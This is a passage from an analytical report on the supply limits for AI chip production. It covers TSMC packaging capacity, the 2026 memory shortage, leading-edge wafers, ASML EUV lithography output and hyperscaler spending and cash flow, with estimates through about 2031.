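TSMC has expanded faster than it said it would. At the announced growth of 1.6x a year, capacity would have reached about 96,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. A later plan called for 110,000, and suppliers now expect more than 130,000. Dean's raw assumption of 2x was therefore much closer to what suppliers now expect than TSMC's announced rate was.

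AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises an article from Taiwan's TechNews, reports a plan for 260,000 wafers a month by 2028. The optimists in the DigiTimes article hope for that level by 2027.

A year's output depends on average packaging capacity during the year, which roughly doubled from about 26,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 54,000 in 2025. Additions of computing power grew 2.7x, so each packaging wafer yielded about 1.3x as much computing power as a year earlier. If computing power per wafer keeps rising at that rate, planned packaging capacity could support growth in annual additions of about 2.4x in 2026 and 2.1x to 2.5x in 2027. A capacity of 260,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028 would allow growth of only 1.7x to 1.8x that year, although TSMC has plenty of time to raise that target.

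All this assumes that memory and wafer supplies keep up and that packaging plants get their machines on time. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported that equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive and that TSMC had not yet finalised how to divide its orders among suppliers.

### The memory shortage of 2026

As packaging capacity grew during 2025, the main shortage moved to memory. Epoch AI finds that the four largest US designers of AI chips used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of the year. US export controls had freed some supply by cutting off Chinese buyers, but the new chips needed enough memory to absorb it. Micron put the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI, memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.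 Both increases are based on spending, so they reflect higher prices as well as more memory.

HBM is made of DRAM, the working memory used in phones and PCs. Stacking and connecting the dies takes a lot of extra silicon. A gigabyte of HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. The wafer area used for one B300's HBM could therefore have made roughly 860 to 1,150 GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for 70 to 100 phones with 12 GB each.

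AI chip designers can't easily save wafers by switching from HBM to ordinary DRAM. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, SemiAnalysis chief executive Dylan Patel said the HBM for Nvidia's Rubin moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM using the same length of chip edge moves at most 0.13. A processor with the slower memory would be idle most of the time, waiting for data.

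Memory also accounts for most of AI's demand for wafers. Patel estimated that a data centre with one gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 170,000 DRAM wafers, compared with 55,000 logic wafers on the 3 nanometre node and 6,000 on the 5 nanometre node.

The shortage also affects consumers. CNAS reports that some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, and that industry analysts expected the PC market to shrink by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. Patel expected a much larger fall in phone sales, from 1.1 billion to perhaps 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. Cheap phones would account for most of the decline, because memory makes up more of their cost and their makers have thinner margins.

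The size of this decline matters for AI because fewer phones leave more memory for data centres. It is unclear how much more memory could be diverted from consumer devices. CNAS writes that AI already accounts for most DRAM demand, while Patel said that consumer devices still used more than half of all memory, though his figure may include flash storage. Cheap phones contain less memory than expensive ones, so halving the number of phones would free less than half of the memory they use.

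New fabs probably won't add meaningful memory capacity until late 2027 or 2028. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and had built almost no new fabs for three or four years. Patel said it then took about a year for AI demand to show up in memory prices and another three to six months for the companies to start building. Fabs take around two years to build. In the meantime, Micron has bought a Taiwanese fab that made older chips, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

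Epoch AI expects memory to remain a bottleneck through 2027, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030. Memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts, so the later date deserves some scepticism. But new memory plants take so long to build that relief before late 2027 is unlikely.

### Leading-edge wafers and the case that chips are the tightest constraint

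CNAS argued in May 2026 that chip manufacturing had replaced electricity as the tightest constraint on AI computing power. Electricity for data centres had been the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but by early 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, was saying that the bottleneck was wafers, not electricity.

Dean's model relied on spare wafer capacity that disappeared within months of publication. TSMC's 3 nanometre lines ran at around 70% of capacity in early 2025 and close to 100% by the end of the year, according to CNAS. TSMC has even delayed maintenance to get more out of its machines. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers took only about 12% of logic output on nodes from 5 to 3 nanometres in 2025, compared with over 90% of packaging, but other customers were using the rest of the wafers.

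AI chips are also moving to the 3 nanometre node, where fewer wafers are available. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUv7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use it, as do many processors for phones and servers. Customers have booked TSMC's 2 nanometre capacity through 2028, and they fully booked a planned fourth fab in Arizona before construction began. A new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer.

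CNAS blames the shortage partly on manufacturers' caution. During the pandemic, buyers ordered more chips than they needed, and manufacturers that expanded to meet these orders ended up with excess capacity. TSMC and the major memory makers then spent less on expansion in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as AI demand took off. Patel said TSMC still favours stable business, so it would rather allocate wafers to Amazon's ordinary server processors than to Amazon's AI chips.

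Refused orders are stronger evidence that TSMC is short of capacity than the statements CNAS lists from many technology executives. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and Patel said that Google could get only 5 to 10% more for 2026. Nvidia also moved wafers from H200s for China to its newer Rubin chips, which would have been unnecessary if TSMC had had wafers to spare. Most of the executives' statements show only that computing power is scarce. Amazon and Google would say much the same if they were short of electricity, and Microsoft was still describing energy as its main concern in late 2025. CNAS also has a reason to emphasise the shortage, because it uses it to argue against selling chips to China.

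Later reports support CNAS on wafers but not on packaging, which CNAS, quoting SemiAnalysis, described as "tight but easing". Wei called packaging capacity "extremely tight" on TSMC's July earnings call (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that all three were in short supply, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the capacity. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) also describes shortages of packaging equipment and materials.

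AI chips used only 12% of leading-edge wafers in 2025, so their share still has room to grow. If their wafer use grows 1.8x a year, how long that growth can continue depends heavily on how fast TSMC expands.

| Growth in total wafer capacity | AI share in 2027 | AI share in 2028 | AI share in 2029 | AI share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% a year | 29% | 46% | 72% | over 100% |
| 30% a year | 23% | 32% | 44% | 61% |

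If the world's leading-edge wafer capacity grows 15% a year, AI chips would need all of it by around 2030. After that, their wafer use could grow only 15% a year, and their computing power about 1.55x a year at Dean's rate of efficiency gains. If capacity grows 30% a year, AI chips would reach the limit in the 2030s. In practice, the slowdown would start before AI chips used every wafer, because phone and PC makers will keep some and many of them have long contracts.

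Capacity may have grown faster recently than Dean's 15%. In 2024, Epoch AI put TSMC's 5 and 3 nanometre capacity at 2.2 million wafers a year. It estimates world supply for AI chips made in 2025 at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, about 90% of them from TSMC. That would mean growth of more than 30% at TSMC, but the two estimates use different methods, and part of the increase could come from getting more wafers from existing lines.

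### How quickly past bottlenecks eased

The method's main weakness is that it treats supply as nearly fixed, although suppliers respond to shortages. Forecasters often start from announced expansion plans, but companies tend to announce more expansion once prices rise or customers offer to pay in advance. TSMC's packaging capacity, for example, is set to end 2026 about 35% above the level that the old plan implied, after only two years. Dean and Epoch AI both allowed for growth of up to 2x a year, but Dean's final figure for 2025 chip production was still too low.

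A less obvious bias works in the other direction. Output depends on the scarcest component, so a shortfall in any one of them limits the whole industry. If three components each have an even chance of reaching a target, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all three reach it is only one in eight. The real odds are better because strong demand encourages all the suppliers at once, but a forecast that combines three central estimates will still tend to be a little too high.

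The record on packaging is also a poor guide to wafers and memory. TSMC could add packaging lines quickly because the process is simpler and machines arrive within a year. Fabs take at least two years to build, so the fabs that will supply most of the wafers for 2027 already exist or are under construction. Even in packaging, faster expansion did not end the shortage, because demand grew faster still.

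AI companies got around earlier shortages of logic and memory largely by outbidding phone and PC makers. Patel said in March 2026 that this was no longer possible, yet also predicted that falling phone sales would free up memory for AI chips. The second claim is more convincing, because higher prices should keep moving some wafers and memory to AI, and Apple's move to the 2 nanometre node should free some 3 nanometre capacity. However, each of these gains can happen only once and leaves less capacity that can be shifted to AI later.

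Packaging could support growth of 2.1x to 2.5x in 2027, but growth near the lower end seems more likely because few new memory fabs will open before the end of that year. The outlook for 2028 is much less certain. New memory fabs should help, and companies still have time to order more packaging equipment, but Patel expects the supply of ASML's lithography machines to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029.

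## The limit set by lithography machines

Patel's claim that ASML will become the main constraint rests on a simple calculation of how many EUV machines are needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips. Several of the inputs have changed since March 2026, mostly in ways that favour AI chip production.

### What an EUV machine does

A lithography machine projects the pattern of each mask onto the coated wafer, and the wavelength of its light limits how fine that pattern can be. The best of the older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so it can print much smaller features in one exposure. A fab can make some of these features with DUV light through multi-patterning, which means splitting the pattern between several masks and exposing the layer several times. Each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of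 misalignment.

EUV light is hard to produce. Van Gerven (2026) explains in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* that the machine fires laser pulses at microscopic droplets of tin in a vacuum chamber. Patel says the first two pulses shape each droplet and the third makes it emit EUV light. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine directs it with mirrors instead of lenses.

The mask and the wafer sit on separate stages, which sweep in opposite directions while the machine exposes an area of 26 by 33 mm. The machine repeats this sweep dozens of times to cover one wafer, and the stages accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity. Each layer must line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres.

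A 3 nanometre wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography. About 20 of these are EUV passes, each of which exposes the whole wafer once. Memory wafers need fewer EUV passes, but the number is rising. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in July that memory makers were replacing multi-patterning with single EUV exposures to cut costs, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

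### Why ASML's output is hard to raise

An EUV machine has four main parts, and each has its own supply chain. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source. The mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. Patel puts the total number of suppliers at over ten thousand.

The optics, made by the German company Zeiss, illustrate the difficulty. Patel estimates that each machine needs about 18 mirrors, so building 65 machines a year takes about 1,200. That is too few for mass production, and a small flaw in a mirror's coating or curve can ruin the image. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and new staff would need long training.

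Delivery also takes many months. ASML builds and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in many planes, then reassembles and retests it.

Patel also blames caution. Each company in the supply chain expects less growth than its customers do, so the smallest suppliers plan for the least. Money is a smaller obstacle. An EUV machine costs $300 to $400 million, and the machines needed for a gigawatt of AI chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt itself costs roughly $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices, the cost of a gigawatt would rise by only 2 to 3%, even if buyers charged the machines entirely to one year's chips.

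These problems prevent ASML from doubling its output quickly, but output can still grow. ASML expects to ship about 65 EUV machines in 2026, over 50% more than in 2025, according to its *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

### From machines to gigawatts

Patel takes the wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips, including 55,000 on the 3 nanometre node, and multiplies them by the EUV passes that each wafer needs:

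passes for 3 nanometre logic = 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million

passes including 5 nanometre logic and memory = about 2 million

The other 176,000 wafers, nearly all of them for memory, therefore account for about 0.9 million passes, or roughly five each. Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

passes per machine per year = 75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = about 590,000

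machines per gigawatt = 2 million ÷ 590,000 = 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5

Patel estimates that the industry has 250 to 300 lithography machines and will have about 700 by the end of 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 700 machines would be enough to produce 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if they were all used only for AI.

This ceiling is above any single company's plans but below the combined plans of the largest AI developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year, which is about a quarter of the ceiling. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much as OpenAI, and Elon Musk wants to put 100 gigawatts a year into space. Together that is about 256 gigawatts a year, before counting chips for phones, PCs or other AI companies.

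The figure of 200 gigawatts is also slightly too high for 2030, because machines that arrive in December make no chips that year. The average number of machines during 2030 would be about 660, enough for roughly 190 gigawatts.

The weakest input is the speed of 75 wafers an hour. ASML rates its current model at 230, about three times as many, and Patel doesn't explain the difference. Older, slower machines account for part of it. Rated speeds also assume a set dose of light, and fabs often use more for the finest layers, which slows the machines. If the real average were 100 wafers an hour, the ceiling would rise to about 275 gigawatts.

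Wafer supply provides a rough check on these throughput figures. Epoch AI estimated that fabs supplied 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers on the 5 to 3 nanometre nodes for chips made in 2025. Even at 20 passes each, those wafers needed no more than 70 million passes. At 75 wafers an hour, 275 machines could make about 163 million passes a year, leaving a plausible number for memory and other chips. At 230 an hour, they could make about 500 million, and most of that capacity would have gone unused. Patel's low figure is therefore much closer to the truth than ASML's rating, though it could easily be off by a third.

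An estimate from the energy consultancy Enverus at first looks much lower than Patel's. It expects AI to use about 30% of the world's EUV passes in 2030, and chipmakers to produce 25 gigawatts of AI chips that year, with a range of 18 to 35. At that rate, using every pass for AI would produce only about 83 gigawatts.

Most of the gap probably comes from the two sources using different units. Enverus puts production in 2023 at 1.2 gigawatts, which is close to the rated power of the AI chips sold that year and suggests that it counts only chip power, while Patel counts data-centre capacity. A whole site needs about twice the power of its chips, so the Enverus figures imply a ceiling of about 170 gigawatts in Patel's terms. The two sources disagree much more about the share of machines used for AI chips than about how much the machines can produce.

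The 200 gigawatts are the capacity added each year, not the installed total. The *Compute Forecast* of the scenario *Europe 2031* adds up the chips that the machines in Patel's estimate could make from 2026 to 2031 and gets a total of 780 to 870 gigawatts, or 390 to 430 if AI gets half of the capacity. Its own forecast for the world's AI capacity in 2031 is about 370 gigawatts, with growth slowing from 2.2x a year to 1.25x. This forecast is well below the physical limit, mainly because other industries also use EUV machines.

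### How fast the number of machines can grow

Patel gives a ceiling for one year, but his numbers also imply a growth rate. The left half of the table starts with 275 machines, the middle of Patel's range, and adds 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 100 in 2030, with values in between for the other years. The right half uses ASML's newer plans through 2028 and assumes that output keeps growing 30% a year after that. Both halves assume that no machines are retired.

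| Year | Added (Patel) | Installed | Growth | Added (ASML's plans, then 30% a year) | Installed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | 275 | | | 275 | |
| 2026 | 70 | 345 | 25% | 65 | 340 | 24% |
| 2027 | 80 | 425 | 23% | 85 | 425 | 25% |
| 2028 | 90 | 515 | 21% | 110 | 535 | 26% |
| 2029 | 95 | 610 | 18% | 143 | 678 | 27% |
| 2030 | 100 | 710 | 16% | 186 | 864 | 27% |

By Patel's numbers, ASML ships more machines every year, but growth in the installed base slows from 23% in 2027 to 16% in 2030 because each year's shipments are added to a larger total. To return to 25% growth in 2031, ASML would have to ship about 178 machines that year, up from 100 in 2030.

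The 16% is physical growth and excludes improvements in computing power per unit of silicon. If those improvements continue at Dean's 1.35x a year and AI's share of the machines stays the same, the amount of AI computing power produced annually would grow about 1.57x a year (1.16 × 1.35), compared with the current trend of 2.5x.

### ASML's larger plans

Patel thought ASML would make little more than 100 machines a year by 2030, even with a very aggressive expansion. Four months later, in its July results, ASML (2026) said it would increase capacity by 30% in 2027, from around 65 machines in 2026, and was investigating another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts this at 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML would then pass Patel's 2030 level two years early.

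In July, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, described 85 machines as a balance between customers' demand and what suppliers could manage. By October, ASML expected demand to exceed its planned supply in both 2027 and 2028 and was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30% increase, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

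Fouquet says ASML can reach 110 machines in its existing clean rooms. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that the company also began building a second campus in Eindhoven in September. Neither announcement gives a number of machines for 2029 or later.

ASML's new plans don't change the installed base at the end of 2027, because its 65 and 85 machines add up to the same 150 as Patel's 70 and 80. If ASML then stays at 110 machines a year, the installed base would reach 755 in 2030, only 6% more than on Patel's path. The annual ceiling would be about 216 gigawatts.

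The larger gain depends on further expansion after 2028. If that expansion runs at 30% a year, the ceiling for 2030 reaches about 247 gigawatts, and the installed base grows 27% a year instead of 16%. Such growth is far from certain, because each step needs more optics and trained people than the last. But ASML increased its output by over half in 2026 and has since revised its plans upwards, so Patel's limit of about 100 machines a year already looks too low.

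An extra machine that ASML could ship in 2028 would be useful only if a customer started building a fab for it in time. Fouquet says customers are announcing new fabs and accelerating their plans.

### Faster machines

Patel assumed that every machine would process a constant 75 wafers an hour through 2030, and acknowledged in the interview that this was a simplification. ASML's machines are getting faster.

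The next model raises the rated speed from 230 wafers an hour to 260. ASML will ship small quantities in 2027 and more from 2028. Faster models are also becoming a larger share of shipments, because ASML is about to run out of the Zeiss optics for an older, slower machine. Dassen estimated that 30% more machines in 2027 would therefore provide about 45% more wafer capacity than the machines shipped in 2026.

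A stronger light source should bring a larger gain because it shortens each exposure. In February 2026, ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, up from 600 watts, under the conditions that customers require, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026). To reach that power, ASML doubled the rate at which it fires tin droplets, as IO+'s *ASML’s major chipmaking breakthrough boosts output 50%* (2026) explains. CGTN (2026) reported that ASML expects each machine to process about 330 wafers an hour by 2030, and van Gerven gives an eventual target of 400 to 500.

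Going from 230 to 330 in four years means improving by about 9% a year. How much AI chipmakers benefit by 2030 depends on whether machines already in fabs get the faster source. If only the 100 machines shipped in 2030 had it, Patel's ceiling would rise about 6%. If every machine ran 1.4 times as fast as today, the ceiling would rise from 200 gigawatts to about 290.

The outcome should fall between the two. ASML already sells upgrades for installed machines, and customers bought enough in the third quarter of 2026 to push its service and upgrade revenue €400 million above forecast. Upgrades are the fastest way to add capacity because they need no new fab space. But a fab can upgrade an old machine only a limited number of times, and the fab's other tools have to keep pace with it.

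### Wafers taken from phones and PCs

AI chip production used about 20 to 25% of the world's EUV passes in 2025, according to Enverus. Doubling that share would double AI chip production without any new machines. In principle the share could roughly quadruple, but that would leave no EUV capacity for new leading-edge phone and PC processors.

Enverus expects the share to reach only about 30% by 2030, with most growth coming from added machines. That looks too low. *Chip Manufacturing Constraints as a Structural Barrier to Orbital Compute* cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that AI's share of TSMC's 3 nanometre wafers will rise from 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. If that forecast is roughly right, little 3 nanometre capacity will be left for AI to take after 2027. Further gains would have to come from the 2 nanometre node, where phone makers have booked much of the early capacity, and from memory,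 which is already in short supply.

If AI chips' share of EUV capacity rose from 25% to 50% between 2026 and 2030, that would add about 19% a year to growth in AI chip production. On Patel's numbers, the installed base of EUV machines grows by less than that in 2030. The boost from the rising share would end by 2030, and another doubling would require all the EUV capacity in the world.

### Older fabs and older methods

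Patel's interviewer suggested avoiding EUV altogether. Fabs can make 7 nanometre chips with DUV multi-patterning, as Chinese companies do, and Nvidia's A100 of 2020 used a 7 nanometre process. The newer B100 is only about three times as fast as the A100 at 16-bit arithmetic, and part of that gain comes from better design. The interviewer guessed that the industry has about 150,000 wafers a month of 7 nanometre capacity, each worth half as much as a newer wafer, and that this might provide another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

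Patel's own wafer figures suggest far less. A capacity of 150,000 wafers a month is 1.8 million a year. If each wafer is worth half a 3 nanometre logic wafer, that output replaces 900,000 of the latter, enough for about 16 gigawatts of Rubin computing power. This is 8% of the 200-gigawatt ceiling, and reaching it would require every current customer of those lines to give up its wafers. The chips would still need memory, which accounts for over 40% of the EUV passes in Patel's calculation.

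Patel objects that comparing chips by raw speed makes the older ones look better than they are. A 7 nanometre die holds less computing hardware, so developers have to spread a model over more chips. This slows the model down, because data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip but only around one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks.

As evidence, Patel says Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some large models about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper chips, far more than the difference in arithmetic speed would explain. But both generations use the same process node, so the speedup comes mostly from better networking and design, and a new 7 nanometre chip could copy some of those improvements. Patel partly accepts this, and thinks fabs might revive 7 nanometre production if computing power became valuable enough to justify the extra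 cost and electricity.

Memory could, in theory, reduce EUV use by more. Memory makers are adopting EUV because it is cheaper than multi-patterning with DUV, so DUV could still pattern at least some of the layers. If it patterned all of them, a gigawatt of Rubin chips would need at most 1.2 million EUV passes instead of 2 million, and the ceiling would rise to about 340 gigawatts. Memory makers won't go that far, since they would need many more DUV machines and more fab space during a memory shortage. But they could delay moving some layers to EUV, and ASML is also expanding its supply of the most advanced DUV machines, from about 130 in 2026 to a possible 220 in 2028.

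### More computing power from each pass

Better chip designs raise computing power without requiring more lithography machines. With gains compounding at Dean's rate of 1.35x a year, a given area of silicon would provide 3.3 times as much computing power in 2030 as in 2026. No other way around the limit would add nearly as much over those four years.

The gain per EUV pass is probably a little smaller than the gain per wafer, because some of the improvement comes from finer process nodes, which tend to need more lithography. ASML reports that lithography's role is growing in both advanced logic and memory. If passes per logic wafer rose from 20 to 25 by 2030, for example, a yearly gain of 1.35x per wafer would shrink to about 1.28x per pass. Newer chips also carry more memory, which takes additional passes to make.

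None of this raises the limit in gigawatts, so a forecast made only in gigawatts will show growth stopping there even while computing power is still growing quickly.

### Rival machines and High-NA EUV

A competitor could remove this limit by selling large numbers of EUV machines, but Patel thinks none outside China is close to doing so. Patel expects Chinese machines to work by 2030 but not to have reached volume production. Judging by ASML's experience, a prototype would not help for years. ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production.

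The closest alternative is High-NA EUV, ASML's next generation of machines. Their optics collect light over a wider angle and print finer details, so one exposure can replace several on a standard machine. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel has begun volume production of some processors with High-NA machines. Samsung plans to follow in 2028 and TSMC around 2030.

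TSMC makes most AI chips, so High-NA will do little for them before the 2030s. ASML sold only one High-NA machine in the second quarter of 2026. The new machines can reduce the number of passes, but they don't remove the dependence on ASML, which also makes them, and they depend on many of the same specialists.

### One-off gains and gains that compound

The table shows estimates of how much each change could raise the AI computing power made in 2030, compared with Patel's path of 710 machines at today's speed.

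| Change | Effect in 2030 | Further growth after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| ASML reaches 110 machines a year and stops expanding | 1.06x | Slows every year |
| ASML keeps expanding by 30% a year | 1.2x | Compounds while expansion lasts |
| Machines get faster | 1.06x to 1.4x | Continues towards 400–500 wafers an hour |
| AI's share of passes rises from 25% to 50% | 2x | One more doubling at most |
| All 7 nanometre fabs switch to AI chips | about 1.1x | None without new fabs |
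| Memory makers stop using EUV | up to 1.7x | None |
| Computing power per wafer grows 1.35x a year from 2026 | 3.3x | Compounds |

The one-off gains can delay the limit but can't change the growth rate that follows. The next table shows how soon AI would use up all EUV capacity. It starts from a share of 22.5% in 2025, the middle of the Enverus range, and assumes AI's use of EUV grows 1.8x a year, in line with the recent growth in the rated power of new chips.

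| AI's share of EUV capacity | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's path, constant speed | 32% | 47% | 70% | over 100% | |
| ASML expands 30% a year, machines get 9% faster each year | 30% | 40% | 52% | 68% | 88% |

Under Patel's projection, making AI chips would require every EUV machine in the world by 2029. Phone and PC makers will keep some capacity, so the shortage would start around 2028, which fits Patel's date. With ASML's larger plans and faster machines, AI would not need every machine until about 2031. At current growth rates, AI chip production would more than triple in those two extra years.

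Once AI's share stops rising, physical output of AI chips can grow only as fast as EUV capacity. That is about 1.16x a year on Patel's numbers for 2030, or close to 1.4x if ASML keeps expanding and its machines keep getting faster. With Dean's efficiency gains, the computing power produced each year would grow by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9 annually. Growth of 2.5x a year could not continue in either case, but even the slower rate would double annual additions about every 18 months.

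## Spending plans, construction times and market forecasts

The number of fabs and lithography machines in 2030 depends largely on what companies commit to in 2026 and 2027. Published plans are good evidence about the coming year, because buyers have already ordered the chips and builders have started on the data centres. According to Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook*, the 2026 sales figures are solid for this reason, but 2027 and 2028 could turn out very differently. Few companies publish spending figures more than a year ahead, and any company can cut its plans if revenue falls short.

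### What the cloud companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft spent $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They also raised their full-year spending plans.

| Billions of dollars | Spent, July to September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
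|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 79 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 35 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 45 | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 210 | over 640 | 720–740 |

Executives have said only that spending will "increase significantly" or be "meaningfully more" in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars that year.

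Only part of these totals goes to chips bought that year. Patel says a big part of Google's 2026 budget pays for deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029 and for data centres that will open in 2027. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure spending into servers and networking, and the rest into data centres.

Accounting rules also affect reported capital spending. Microsoft's $45 billion includes finance leases, and its cash spending was $39 billion. Meta is paying for 20% of two data-centre projects that will cost $41 billion. It will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029, so much of that cost may never appear in its capital spending.

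The growth rate of spending is more useful than its level. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows annual spending by the large cloud companies rising 1.87x, from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026. If each dollar buys 30% more computing power than a year earlier, the 2026 spending buys about 2.4x as much new computing power as the 2025 spending, close to the 2.5x trend in chip sales.

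### Spending has overtaken operating cash flow

Until recently, the cloud companies could pay for all this from operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated from the accounts of the same four companies and Oracle that their capital spending was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, or a quarter earlier or later depending on the data used.

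*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and brought in $542.9 billion. A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. In the third quarter alone, Amazon fell short by $33.5 billion, Alphabet by $9.1 billion and Meta by $2.1 billion, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Together, these four companies fell short by about $26 billion. Oracle's spending had already passed its cash flow by June. Advisor Perspectives (2026) estimates that the five companies' spending first exceeded their cash flow in the second quarter, which is still within Epoch AI's forecast range.

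Epoch AI's trends implied that Alphabet would go into deficit in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of that year. Both did so earlier, Alphabet by the second quarter of 2026 and Meta by the third. One-off costs explain part of this. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and built up stocks of TPUs to sell, though the fine alone doesn't account for its deficit.

All five companies are still profitable, since they charge the cost of equipment against profits over several years. But when their spending grows faster than their cash flow, they now need outside money to cover the difference. If both trends continue from 2026, when spending and cash flow are roughly equal at $725 billion, the gap would be about $340 billion in 2027 and $1 trillion in 2028.

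The companies have started to raise this money. They cut share buybacks by 83% in the first nine months of the year. Alphabet sold $85 billion of new shares, according to The Decoder, and Microsoft issued its first dollar bonds since 2017. FactSet (2026) also describes a shift to large leasing deals. Investors have been less enthusiastic. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in a day after its October results, and Meta's fell 7%, though Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

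Faster revenue growth could narrow the gap. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% over the year to the third quarter, Microsoft's Azure 48% and Google Cloud 103%. Epoch AI's cash flow trend does not include returns on the new investment. The rating agency S&P expects the large cloud companies to stay in deficit through 2027 and recover by 2029. Funding is therefore unlikely to limit chip purchases in 2027, but raising a trillion dollars in 2028 would be much harder.

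### Contracts that run for years

Long contracts give forecasters some evidence of demand beyond the next budget. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a November 2026 securities filing (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

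Patel estimates that renting a gigawatt of AI capacity costs roughly $10 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic's commitments would cover about 90 gigawatt-years, or 18 gigawatts for five years, if all the money went to rent. In March, Patel estimated that Anthropic had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts.

Chip buyers have made similar promises. Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, for equipment, energy and other supplies. Adding this to Anthropic's total would count some spending twice, because Google will use some of its purchases to supply the computing power that Anthropic rents from it.

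A commitment is also reliable only if the company that made it can pay. Patel says suppliers refused for about four months to sign new deals with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay, then changed their minds once it had raised more money. Anthropic can honour its contracts only if its revenue keeps growing fast or investors keep funding it.

### Which decisions determine output in 2029 to 2031

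The next table shows when a decision made in late 2026 would start to add capacity. Most of the lead times come from a 2025 essay by Epoch AI, and the others from TSMC and its equipment suppliers.

| Decision in late 2026 | Typical lead time | Adds capacity from |
|---|---|---|
| Buy chips | about 6 months | 2027 |
| Add a packaging line | about 1 year | late 2027 |
| Build a data centre | 1–2 years | late 2027 or 2028 |
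| Build a gigawatt-scale data centre | 1–3 years | late 2027 to 2029 |
| Put new machines in an existing fab | about 2 years | late 2028 |
| Build a large power plant | 2–3 years, sometimes 6 | late 2028 to 2032 |
| Build a new leading-edge fab from scratch | 4–5 years | late 2030 or 2031 |
| Develop a new process node and build capacity for it | 5–7 years | late 2031 to 2033 |

The wait for a grid connection varies too much by site to give a single figure. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said cloud companies had told him that they had begun arranging power five to six years ahead.

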